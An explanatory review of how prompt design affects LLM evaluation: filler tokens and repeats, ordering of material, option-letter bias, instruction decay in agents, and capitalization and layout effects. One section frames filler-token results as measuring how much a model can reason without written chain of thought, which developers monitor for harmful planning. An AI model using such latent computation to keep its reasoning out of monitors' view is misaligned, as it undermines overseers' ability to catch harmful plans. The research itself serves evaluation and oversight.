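Greenblatt suggests that models become able to use repeats at a fairly sharp threshold of capability, and that above it repeats help by a roughly constant amount. Percentages are a poor way to check this. Sonnet 3.5 rose by 5.2 points from 20.9% and Opus 4.5 by 6.0 points from 45.2%, so Opus 4.5, the stronger model, gained more in absolute terms but less in relative terms.

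Greenblatt therefore converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to solve the problems that the model solves half the time. Greenblatt used Opus 4.5 to estimate how many minutes each competition problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. For models above the threshold, repeats lengthened the horizon by about 0.4 doublings, or a factor of about 1.3. A model that could solve three-minute problems half the time would solve four-minute problems at the same rate with repeats.

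The estimate of 0.4 doublings depends on difficulty ratings from one of the models under test, though models did fail more often on problems rated harder. The evidence for the threshold is weaker. If the threshold depended on skill at these problems, models with equal scores on a single copy should respond similarly to repeats. Opus 3 and GPT-4o both scored 19.2%, but five copies raised Opus 3 to 21.9% and left GPT-4o at 19.1%. Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-5.1 both scored 20.9%, but repeats raised Sonnet 3.5 to 26.1% and lowered GPT-5.1 to 20.3%. Greenblatt concedes that the threshold only correlates with the baseline score. How companies train their models probably matters too. Models seem to get better at using filler gradually as they become more capable, with no sharp threshold, until filler helps about as much as repeats.

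The effect of filler also varies by task within a single model. In Baherwani and colleagues' tests of 13 models, counting to 100 raised DeepSeek V3.2's score by 7.3 points on multiplication and lowered it by 1.8 points on arithmetic. GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on the same arithmetic without filler, although the researchers could not rule out that it had reasoned before answering. Such tests will soon be too easy to show how filler affects the strongest models, if they aren't already.

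### Inside the filler

All of this evidence comes from scores. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) instead examines the internal states of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, to find out what they compute at filler positions. It uses the logit lens, which treats a model's internal state at some layer as if it were the final one and shows which token the model would produce from it.

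On questions like the one about tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were still there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

A model may not use a number in its answer even if researchers can read that number from its internals. To test whether the model used such a number, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They copied the stored results at the filler positions from the first question into the model's run on the second. Before the copying, the first question's answer ranked around 96th among the possible next tokens in that run. Afterwards it ranked 11th, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

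In a finer-grained version of the experiment, with two facts and 53 filler positions, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the first number was readable. This moved the other question's answer up 65 places, nearly as far as the 70 places from transplanting all the filler. Transplanting the remaining 41 positions moved it 12 places. So these models work on the question while processing the filler dots, and their answers depend on the results.

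A gain from filler is not enough to show that the model used the filler to compute. On multiplication problems without worked examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% with no filler and 60.9% with filler after the question. Baherwani and colleagues then prevented the filler tokens from using any earlier part of the prompt, including the question, and the model still scored 60.7%. A second run had a much lower baseline of 41.8%, but filler again helped even with this restriction. Since the model could not have worked on the problem at those positions, the filler must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how attention is spread over the rest of the prompt.

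### Beyond arithmetic

Greenblatt's data don't show whether filler and repeats help with anything except arithmetic. They improved the model's performance on word problems, but most of those problems end in a calculation, and the model may have been making mistakes only in that step.

Later experiments found gains on tasks other than arithmetic. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tests questions that combine several facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Filler text counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Opus 4 rose from 17% to 31% on two steps, but only from 5% to 7% on three. Many of these questions still involve adding a number to 1900 to get a year. Brauer and colleagues avoided arithmetic by asking for a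 letter in a name, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Dots or counting raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task from 61% to 70%.

It is still unclear whether anything other than the arithmetic improves in competition problems, and how much of the gain from repeats comes from computation. When Opus 4.5 had to add two facts without seeing any solved examples, five copies of the question raised its score from 64.7% to 84.7%. With five copies and ten solved examples, it scored 85.7%. Repeats apparently provided much of the benefit that examples normally provide, and Greenblatt does not know why.

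### Why padding with periods did nothing

Leviathan and colleagues' padding control now looks less decisive. The use of periods probably doesn't explain why the padding failed to help, since Brauer and colleagues found that dots helped DeepSeek V3 about as much as counting did. The instruction to ignore the periods probably doesn't explain it either, since Opus 4.5 did just as well when Greenblatt described the filler as a distraction.

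The choice of models explains part of the padding experiment's null result. The experiment included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, neither of which gained from filler in Greenblatt's tests. But it also included DeepSeek V3, and Brauer and colleagues used filler to raise that model's score on short systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%. They may have used a later version of the model. Greenblatt found almost no gain for DeepSeek V3, and a commenter on Redwood Research's blog reported no significant gain. The task evidently matters a great deal. Most of the benchmarks in the padding experiment were school science, general knowledge and word problems, which offer fewer separate quantities to calculate in parallel.

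Solved examples may also matter. The padded prompts that Leviathan and colleagues print contain none, but Greenblatt used ten and Brauer and colleagues used five, with filler included in the examples. Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. At one filler length, 13 of them lowered the model's multiplication score when the prompt had no examples, and all 17 raised it when the prompt had ten. A model may need examples of filler followed by a short correct answer before it treats such a prompt as normal.

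The padding control therefore can't show that extra positions are useless to a model. To test this, an evaluator would need to include solved examples and a task with parallel steps.

### What evaluators can take from this

For most purposes, an evaluator should let the model reason, because no amount of repetition comes close to the same accuracy. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 51.2% when it was given five copies of each problem and no room to reason.

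Tests without written reasoning have a narrower use. Some developers read a model's reasoning to catch it planning something harmful, and they need to know how much it can work out without writing anything down. A score from a prompt with only one copy of the question is too low, by 14 points for Opus 4.5 on arithmetic. Using five copies and a few solved examples would remove most of the error at little cost. The evaluator would also have to report how many outputs contained reasoning or broke the format, since those outputs produced the largest rise and possibly the largest fall in these experiments.

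The earliest model that gained from repeats in Greenblatt's tests was Opus 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Its gain of 2.7 points would be weak evidence by itself (*p* = 0.016, with 21 models tested), but Sonnet 3.5, released later that year, gained about twice as much, which leaves little doubt that the effect is real. Models therefore had this ability more than a year and a half before Greenblatt described it. By then, Anthropic no longer offered these models to the public, so a colleague had to run them for Greenblatt. The negative results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 were correct, but within a year they no longer applied to newer models, so a prompt change that doesn't help one generation of models is worth trying again on the next.

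## Changing the order of the prompt

Reordering a prompt can help by giving tokens access to information they need. But it can also raise the score because the new order matches a bias, for example when a model tends to pick option A and the new order puts the right answer there.

A gain from reordering a prompt is evidence of an ability that a user could draw on only if the user could choose the better order without knowing the answer. Any user can put a question below a passage, but moving the correct multiple-choice option to position A requires knowing which option is correct.

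### The question before or after the material

Ok and Lee found an average accuracy gap of 14.7 points between passage-first and passage-last prompts. The gap was larger for longer passages. It was 6 to 7 points on two datasets with short passages, and 21 and 25 points on two sets of longer school reading texts. The models could still repeat the options when asked, getting 94.7% right in the worse layout and 93.5% in the better one. But they apparently made little use of the passage in the worse layout, since accuracy was almost the same when the passage was removed.

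The cause seems to be left-to-right processing rather than attention. FalconMamba-7B, which has no attention but processes text strictly in order, lost 18.5 points. Dream, a model of similar size that lets tokens draw on later ones within a block, lost almost nothing.

The effect persists in Gemini 3 Flash, a recent commercial model, but written reasoning nearly removes it. With reasoning off, the model scored 87.4% with the passage first and 75.5% with it last. Asking for step-by-step reasoning shrank the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0. In the smaller open models, it only halved the gap, to 7.5 points. A model writes its reasoning after the whole prompt, so it can compare the options with the passage, and stronger models presumably do this better.

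Ok and Lee found a similar gap without answer options. They gave ten models five retrieved passages, one of which contained the answer, and scored the models' answers by word overlap with the correct one. Putting the question after the passages raised the score by 15.1 points. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of reasoning models and distracting text, also recommends putting the question last, after anything retrieved from tools. Its largest drop in performance came from placing unrelated chat history after the question, which often led the model to answer the last chat message instead. In those cases the model was confused about which question to answer, and better access would not necessarily fix that.

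In a multiple-choice test, it helps to put the options after both the passage and the question. This fits the finding by Leviathan and colleagues that repeating the prompt improved results more when the options came first.

### The order of worked examples

Testers often put a few solved examples before the real question. Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders, and eight in 40,320. *Order Matters* (2025) recounts two early findings on the effect of order. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues reported that GPT-3's accuracy could vary by tens of percentage points when only the order changed. A year later, Lu and colleagues found that on tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive, models came close to the best results then known with some orders and did little better than guessing with others.

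A simple bias could explain more of the effect of example order than access to earlier text does. Suppose a prompt shows two positive reviews and then two negative ones, and the model tends to repeat the most recent label. It will call ambiguous reviews negative, and if the tester reverses the examples, it will call the same reviews positive. Access is probably not the main reason because, although the model can draw on earlier examples when it reads later ones, it can draw on all of them when it reaches the real question, whatever their order.

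*SMMILE* (2025), a test with medical images, found a bias of this kind. In 69 problems, at least one example had the same answer as the question, and models did better on these problems when such an example came last. A model could score higher this way by copying the last answer, without understanding the image any better. A tester would also have to know the answer to put the examples in this order.

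It is less clear how much example order matters for the strongest current models, particularly when they reason in writing. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that larger models within a series were less sensitive to prompt changes than smaller ones, and that chat models were less sensitive than their base models. Both findings suggest that example order matters less today, but the evidence is indirect because the study measured prompt changes in general.

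### Option letters and positions

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two sources of bias in multiple-choice tests. A model may favour a letter, perhaps because "A" is more common in English than "D", or a position, such as the last option because it is the most recent. Letter and position usually coincide, because the first option is nearly always A. The study moved the correct answer through all four places and found that some models avoided D, but the results did not show whether they avoided the letter or the position. Labelling the first option D would help to separate the two.

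Suppose a test has 100 questions with four options each. A model knows the answer to 60 and picks A on the other 40. The tester now moves the correct options:

| Correct option always at | Questions known | Lucky answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| B | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| D | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Moving the correct options from D to A raises the model's score from 60 to 100, although its knowledge is unchanged. The average over the four placements is 70, which a model with the same knowledge would also average by guessing at random on the questions it can't answer.

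This holds for any letter preference. Let *k* be the share of questions the model knows, and let *b*ⱼ be the probability that it picks letter *j* on the rest. If the correct option is always at *j*, the expected score is *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*ⱼ. The four values of *b*ⱼ add up to one, so the average score over the letters is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, which doesn't depend on the preference but still includes credit for guessing. Correcting the 70% average for that credit gives (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60%, which is the share the model knows.

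The tester rotates the options by moving the first to the end and each of the others up one place. With four options, four rotations put every option in every position once, so the tester doesn't need to run all 24 orders.

The calculation assumes that the model has either full knowledge of an answer or none. If its knowledge is partial, a letter bias can also hide that knowledge. Suppose the model gives the correct option 4 points for content and each of the three wrong options 2, then adds 3 points to whichever option is at A. The correct option wins with 7 points when it is at A, but in any other position it loses by 4 points to 5 to the wrong option at A. Averaging accuracy over the four rotations therefore gives one correct answer in four, no better than chance. But if the tester adds up each option's points over the rotations, the correct option gets 19 and each of the others gets 11,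 so the tester can identify the correct answer without an answer key.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026), a study of small models that run on a user's own computer, reports that other researchers, Hanna and Feng, often improved accuracy by rotating the options, while two methods that removed the letters did not reliably help. It also describes a correction that needs less computation, by Zheng and colleagues, who identified the letters as a main cause of the bias. Their method estimates a model's letter preference from rotations of a few questions, then subtracts that preference on the remaining questions.

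Letter bias becomes harder to see as models improve. *Bits or permutations?* splits the unevenness in a model's choice of letters into how often its answer changes when the options move and how strongly those changes favour particular letters. Across 41 models and 12 benchmarks, the first factor varied with accuracy and uncertainty, and the second with the model's letter preference. An accurate model can therefore still prefer certain letters but rarely show it. The paper cites a 2026 experiment by Tamba that tested four commercial models on every answer order and could detect the bias only when a model's accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. So a model that shows no bias on an easy test may still show it on a harder one.

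A test for bias should be able to show that there is none, and an insignificant difference alone does not show this. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) shuffles the answers of an American law school admission test and adds an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference of more than two points. The answer key needs checking too, because a model that prefers A gets an undeserved advantage if A is correct too often. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had language models write multiple-choice questions and found that most of them tended to put the correct answer at A in mathematics. The tendency was weaker in reasoning models but did not disappear.

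### The order of premises

The order of the premises in a logic problem doesn't change what follows from them. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on problems with rules such as "If fum, then wozz" and asked for a step-by-step proof. On problems that needed 12 rules, GPT-4-turbo produced a valid proof 96.5% of the time when the rules were listed in the order the proof used them. The rate was 84.0% in reverse order and between 76.0% and 84.5% in three mixed orders. PaLM 2-L's success rate fell from 88.0% in proof order to 57.5% in reverse.

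The models tended to apply the rules in the order in which they appeared. When they could not yet use the next rule, they sometimes invented the missing fact. GPT-4-turbo did this in 1.5% of proofs when the rules were in proof order and in 10% to 12.5% in the other orders. The order affected the models even though the experiment required them to write out their reasoning.

However, a tester needs the proof to sort rules into proof order. The sorted prompt therefore gives the model the sequence of steps, which is much of the problem. The gain over a random order comes partly from this information, not just from the presentation, and someone who needed the model to find the proof could not reproduce the gain.

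Chen and colleagues also rewrote 220 school mathematics problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the rest, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The correct answer is 240 bills. When the lost bills were mentioned only at the end of the story, one model subtracted ten $5 bills as its last step and answered 290. GPT-4-turbo scored 94.1% on the original problems and 85.0% on the rewritten ones. The drop probably overstates the effect of an ordinary shuffle, because the researchers searched the possible orders for one that made a model fail and could base the rewritten problem on it.

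Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a much smaller effect in newer models. Their prompts describe a queue ("Amy is in front of Bob") and ask about the two people at its ends. Reshuffling the statements changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. But both orders were random, so the experiment doesn't show how much putting the statements in proof order would help. Rewording the statements ("Bob is behind Amy") had a larger effect, lowering accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5 at minimal reasoning effort.

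Reasoning removed most of these differences. On queues of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 77.1% on the original prompts and 82.6% on versions that were both reworded and reshuffled. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% and 99.4%. A large gap returned only at 2,048 people, where the scores were 94.0% and 65.0%, though the researchers also built those prompts differently.

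Average scores can hide how often the order and wording matter. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original prompts and 72.0% on the changed ones, yet on a third of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. It got at least one version right on 87.5% of the pairs, but this is weak evidence that it can solve that many of the problems. These are yes-or-no questions, so guessing independently on each version would give at least one right answer 75% of the time.

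Reasoning does not always remove the effect of order. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four open reasoning models could tell if a list of either-or constraints could all be true at once. Shuffling the list significantly changed accuracy in every family of problems. In one family it improved accuracy, apparently because adjacent related constraints had led the models to settle too early on a wrong structure. Moving a single connecting constraint made no significant difference, possibly because the models often rewrote the problem as an unordered set before solving it.

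The best order also differs between models. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), the score measured correlation with the correct answers. Shuffling the statements of several witnesses raised GPT-4o's score by 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16. GPT-4o worked from top to bottom either way, and the shuffled order happened to suit this. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found large effects with only two premises. On one kind of inference, Code Llama 13B went from 0% to about 80% when the more specific premise came first, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse.

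Order seems to matter mainly when the model still has to work out the answer. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished reasoning and asked models to extract the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, shuffling did not change the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V3.1.

A model can cope well with reordering and still keep track of the order. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models chains of rules in 50 different orders. The internal states of the more accurate models differed more clearly between the orders, with a rank correlation of up to 0.86, though the link was weaker on longer chains. This correlation doesn't show whether keeping track of the order made the models more accurate.

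### Facts and questions in the middle of a long text

In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that models used information best when it was at the beginning or end of a long input and worst when it was in the middle. They called this effect "lost in the middle". The final tokens can draw on the middle as well as the beginning, so a lack of access can't explain the difference. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) summarizes a common explanation: tokens at either end get a large share of the attention whether or not they are relevant.

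Researchers disagree about why models use information in the middle of a prompt less well than information at the beginning or end. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives this weakness from the architecture. It finds the weakness in models before any training and shows that the first training steps deepen it. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) attributes it to the tasks models learn. Tasks that require recalling distant information favour the beginning of the text, tasks that depend on recent information favour the end, and training on both leaves the middle weakest. Both explanations could be right if training reinforces a weakness that was there from the start.

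Good models can now easily find a single fact anywhere in a long text. *TimeStampEval* (2025) cites OpenAI's report that GPT-4.1 retrieved a planted sentence every time, wherever it appeared in a million-token text. Solving a problem placed in the middle is harder. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed school mathematics problems at the end or in the middle of long texts made up of similar problems with worked solutions, similar problems without solutions, or unrelated prose. The table shows accuracy in percent at about 64,000 tokens for one older model and four newer ones.

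| Model | Among solved problems: end | Middle | Among unsolved problems: end | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2-Flash (older) | 96 | 8 | 98 | 4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100 | 68 | 84 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100 | 96 | 100 | 82 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 64 |
| GLM-5.1 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 50 |

Each figure rests on only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the largest drops are far beyond chance. Distance alone does not explain them, since MiMo-v2-Flash scored 98% with the problem at the end and 100% with it in the middle when the surrounding text was unrelated prose. The five older models often solved the wrong problem. When the target problem was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers were correct answers to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Such a score is a poor measure of mathematical ability, although a user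 with a long document would still get a wrong answer.

At 8,000 tokens, adding a copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models in the study to within four points of the score they usually got with the problem there. Putting two copies in the middle helped much less reliably, as Qwen 2.5-7B stayed at 4% while Kimi k2.5 rose from 40% to 92%. The position of the extra copy therefore mattered more than the repetition, perhaps because a problem at the end is clearly the one to answer.

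The evidence on whether reasoning reduces the effect of order is mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models performed more evenly across positions when they had to find an answer among several documents. But three of the four newer models in the table reasoned by default, and their losses among unsolved problems were not consistently larger or smaller than those of GLM-5.1, which did not reason by default. Reasoning may help a model find a specified fact, but help less when the model is answering the wrong question.

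### Instructions given early in an agent's task

An AI agent works on a task in many steps, and each command, web page or error message adds text to its context. An instruction from the start may be thousands of tokens away when it becomes relevant. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of where agents fail, gives the example of a database agent that forgets it must "never modify production". The instruction may have dropped out of the agent's context, or it may still be there but no longer affect what the agent does.

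Reordering a prompt can't help a model use information that is no longer in it, and instructions and feedback can drop out quickly if an agent keeps rewriting a short summary of its progress. *AMBER* (2026), a paper on web agents, found that feedback from the environment remained in such a summary in 25.6% of runs after two steps and in 0.8% after five. Agents with this kind of memory repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average after the first rejection, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their notes.

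If the instruction is still in the context, it shares the model's attention with everything that came later. If attention were spread evenly, a 200-token instruction would get 10% of it in a 2,000-token context and 0.4% in a 50,000-token one. Real models don't spread attention evenly, so *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) measured the loss of influence in small models. Xiang put two different prompts before the same human-written text and compared the model's internal states as the text went on. Beyond the first layers, each tenfold increase in length left only about 20% to 28% of the difference between those states. Artificially boosting attention to the instruction made models follow it more often, but also made them echo it in their answers.

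A simpler change is to restate the task near the end of the prompt. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) put a task description at the top, followed by earlier questions and answers. Without those earlier questions and answers, Claude Sonnet was about 13% more accurate than the smaller Claude Haiku. After a few thousand tokens on other subjects, Sonnet fell behind, at worst to half of Haiku's accuracy. Restating the task just before the final question recovered much of the loss. An evaluator who stated the task only at the top could have wrongly concluded that Sonnet was the weaker model.

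Compliance also depends on when in the answer a rule applies. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models could follow a formatting rule while solving a mathematics problem. Compliance fell most for rules that applied only at the end of the answer. DeepSeek's compliance with an instruction to finish with a set phrase fell by 50 points, while compliance with a ban on certain words did not change. In long contexts, formatting the rule more prominently and adding a reminder raised compliance by 13 to 21 points.

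Moving an instruction can also improve accuracy in one part of a task and reduce it in another. *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark in which models fill gaps in long documents, usually gives the instruction at the end. Placing it near the beginning or in the middle improved accuracy for gaps near the instruction and reduced it for distant ones. For an agent, whose task may depend on one early rule, a reminder at the right moment is likely to work better than any fixed position. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) uses a second model to give such reminders. They helped most when they repeated a specific rule or observation that the agent was about to ignore, such as an airline's policy from many turns earlier or a file edit that had already failed.

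A reminder can do harm if it is wrong or out of date. *The Compliance Trap* (2026) gave web agents memories that conflicted with their current task and found that constantly repeating them did more damage on longer tasks. Placing the memory next to the current web page instead of in the opening instructions did not solve the problem. Supplying memories only after the agent had failed worked better than always supplying them. An evaluator can safely restate the original task, which stays true throughout, but should be more careful with notes the agent made along the way.

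## Capital letters, formatting and phrases that stress importance

A tester can try to draw a model's attention to part of a prompt without moving it, by using capital letters, a heading or a phrase such as "this is urgent". Models learn from text in which writers emphasize what matters, so they may well give emphasized words more weight. But emphasis can also hint at which answer the writer thinks is right, or which instruction the writer cares about most. If a model follows such a hint, its score will change even though it is no better at the task.

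### What capitals do to tokens and attention

The number of extra tokens a capitalized word takes depends on the tokenizer. In examples from Dillitzer and colleagues, Llama 3's tokenizer splits "unbelievably" into three tokens and "UNBELIEVABLY" into six. Gemma 2's tokenizer keeps "RUNNING" as one token, while Mistral's splits it into three. Capitalizing whole prompts increased their token count by 7.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

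They took the words to emphasize in each prompt (the target) from the benchmark's answer labels. They tried 15 styles. Twelve combined one of four cases for the target (capitals, title case, alternating case such as "mErCuRy", or lowercase) with one of three kinds of surrounding text. The other three put the whole prompt in a single style. The text experiments covered seven non-reasoning models (1 to 14 billion parameters) and two reasoning models. They used two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, and the reading test SQuAD 2.0.

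In Qwen2.5-7B, the target received about 4.2% of the attention in ordinary text, averaged over the three benchmarks. Capitals raised this by about 2 percentage points and alternating case by almost 2.8.

Some of the increase may come from capitals splitting words into more tokens, since the researchers add up the attention to all of the target's tokens. On SQuAD, the target's share of attention rose from 2.9% to 5.6% when only the target was in capitals, and to 5.5% when the whole prompt was. Capitals can't raise every word's share, because the shares add up to 100%, so perhaps the answers, which are often names, split into more tokens than the words around them. Dillitzer and colleagues checked for this using short sentences in which changing the case didn't change the number of tokens. Capitals still drew an extra 0.54 points of attention, so the effect is real, though it may be smaller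 than the main figure.

Attention weights also don't reliably show how much a model uses a word. Xiang calls them a misleading proxy for information flow, because models give heavy weight to some tokens that carry little of the prompt's content.

The accuracy results look more impressive. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Ordinary text | Target in capitals | Everything in capitals | Target in alternating case |
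|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.5 | 17.3 | 13.3 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.9 | 32.2 | 23.9 | 18.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 18.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 44.6 | 29.7 | 21.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.1 | 40.9 | 39.6 | 31.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.6 | 44.2 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7 | 61.1 | 51.7 | 51.1 |

The paper reports gains of up to 8.95 points from capitalizing the target and losses of up to 13.96 points from alternating case. Both figures match Llama 3.1 8B's average changes over the three benchmarks.

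### Capitals that mark the right answer

The target came from the answer labels, and Dillitzer and colleagues describe no separate rule for multiple-choice questions. They searched each prompt for the labelled answer and changed the case of the matching text. In a multiple-choice question, that text is the correct option, so the model apparently saw questions like this one:

Which planet is closest to the Sun? (A) Venus (B) MERCURY (C) Mars (D) Earth

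A model with no information about planets could answer this correctly by choosing the option in capitals. Doing so occasionally would be enough to produce the gains in the table. Mistral 7B answered about 70% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong when they were in ordinary text. Choosing the option in capitals on about a fifth of those would have raised its score by the reported 14.8 points.

The researchers used the labels because they wanted to measure how case affects attention, and relying on another program to predict which words to emphasize would have added errors. This choice is reasonable for studying attention, but it makes the accuracy gains very hard to interpret.

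Several details of the results suggest that the capitals helped by pointing to the answer. Averaged over the seven models, capitalizing the target in otherwise ordinary text added 8.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 6.7 on ARC, but only 1.25 on SQuAD, where the model has to write the answer itself instead of choosing from options. SQuAD scores here measure word overlap with the correct answer. The difference isn't conclusive, since the capitals mark the answer on SQuAD too. But a model can lose points on SQuAD by wording its answer differently or by failing to notice that a question has no answer, and pointing to the answer would help less with those mistakes.

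Another of the paper's experiments shows that a model readily picks out a capitalized word when nothing else makes one stand out. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to generate 500 neutral sentences, chose one word in each, and asked Qwen2.5-7B which word it had focused on most. It named the chosen word 12.6% of the time in ordinary text and 93.0% of the time when that word was in capitals and the rest in lowercase. The researchers took this as a sign that the model's reports match its attention. But the model may have just named the word that looked emphasized, and it could do the same when it has to guess on an exam question.

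The losses from alternating case also have more than one possible explanation. On ARC, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.6% to 41.9% when the correct option was in alternating case and everything else was in lowercase. The paper attributes this to the odd spelling disrupting the word's meaning, and the model's internal representation of the target did move further from its usual value with alternating case than with capitals. But the model may have avoided the correct option because it looked garbled. On SQuAD, putting the answer in alternating case lowered the average score by only 0.7 points, which suggests the models could still find and copy such words. However, copying a phrase takes less understanding than judging whether it is true. If models avoid garbled options, putting a wrong option in alternating case should raise their scores.

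None of the 15 styles singles out a wrong option. The usual test for a leaked answer is to capitalize a wrong option at random, which would show whether the models choose whichever option is capitalized.

### Emphasis without the answer key

A user who doesn't know the answer can't capitalize the correct option. The only capitalization in the study that such a user could have applied is capitalizing the whole prompt, which neither helped nor did much harm. Averaged over the seven models, it lowered the score by 0.6 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.3 on ARC, and raised it by 0.7 on SQuAD. The ARC percentages are all consistent with a test of 117 questions, so the change there amounts to one or two questions per model.

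The study doesn't test capitalizing a word that matters in the question, as a careful person normally would with "NOT" in "Which of these is NOT a mammal?" This might help a model that tends to overlook the word. The attention results make this plausible, but they don't show that accuracy would improve.

On HumanEval, where models write short programs, capitalizing the target raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate from 11.9% to 17.0%. Putting the whole prompt in lowercase, which emphasizes nothing, raised it by the same amount, so this test also leaves it unclear whether emphasis caused the gain.

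### Reasoning models and images

Dillitzer and colleagues found that letter case typically changed the accuracy of the two reasoning models by less than half a point. They suggest that reasoning reduces the effect of case because the model recovers the meaning of the words and discards their appearance. If so, evaluators could ignore capitals when testing most current models.

The scores don't support the conclusion that the models ignore capitals, because they were too low to show much of an effect. In ordinary text, Qwen3-4B-Thinking got 3.7% on MMLU-Pro and 6.8% on ARC, and gpt-oss-20B got 0.3% and 0.9%. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's ARC score was the same in all 15 styles. Guessing would give about 25% on ARC, where most questions have four options. Both models are far better than that, so something probably went wrong in collecting the answers. Perhaps the responses ended before the models had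 finished reasoning, or the scoring program failed to detect the answers.

The researchers measured attention while the model was processing the prompt, before it had generated any text, so its written reasoning can't have reduced the effect on attention. The increases were small in percentage points mainly because the target drew little attention to begin with. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, capitals raised the target's share of attention on ARC from about 0.6% to 0.9%, a relative increase at least as large as the rise from 6.1% to 8.2% in Qwen2.5-7B.

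It is still plausible that capital letters affect reasoning models less, since a model that works out the answer relies less on hints. Showing this would require a benchmark on which these models score well above chance.

The paper also tested four models that handle images, two of them reasoning models. It changed the case of an object's name in the text but didn't change the picture. Averaged over all 15 styles, total attention to the image fell by about 12%, but the named object received a larger share of the remaining attention. In one of the reasoning models, a capitalized name among words in alternating case reduced attention to the image by 44%. The paper gives no accuracy figures for this experiment, but an evaluator has reason to be careful with emphasis when the answer depends on a picture.

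### Markup and layout

Headings, labels, line breaks and table formats also make some parts of a prompt more prominent than others. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) varied details such as the spacing, the separators and the case of labels like "Question:", and found that Llama 2 13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points between formats.

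Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Orchestration Markup Language*, separated a prompt's content from its layout, as a web page separates text from its style sheet. They could generate 73,926 layouts from a single prompt for answering questions about tables. They tested 100 of these, chosen at random, on 283 questions with eight inexpensive models. The table shows the accuracy of the worst and best layouts in percent. It also shows how consistent the ranking of the layouts was across repeated random splits of the questions, where 1 means an identical ranking each time.

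| Model | Worst layout | Best layout | Stability of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.7 | 32.2 | 0.93 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.0 | 61.8 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 13.8 | 55.5 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 70B | 15.2 | 65.7 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 17.7 | 48.1 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.2 | 75.3 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 68.2 | 82.3 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.7 | 83.0 | 0.31 |

The weaker models did extremely badly with some layouts, and their rankings were fairly stable, so the differences are real. But Phi-3 probably scored 0.7% because the layout led it to answer in a form that the scoring program rejected, not because it couldn't read a table. That would be a prompt artifact. The published accuracies don't separate such cases from wrong answers.

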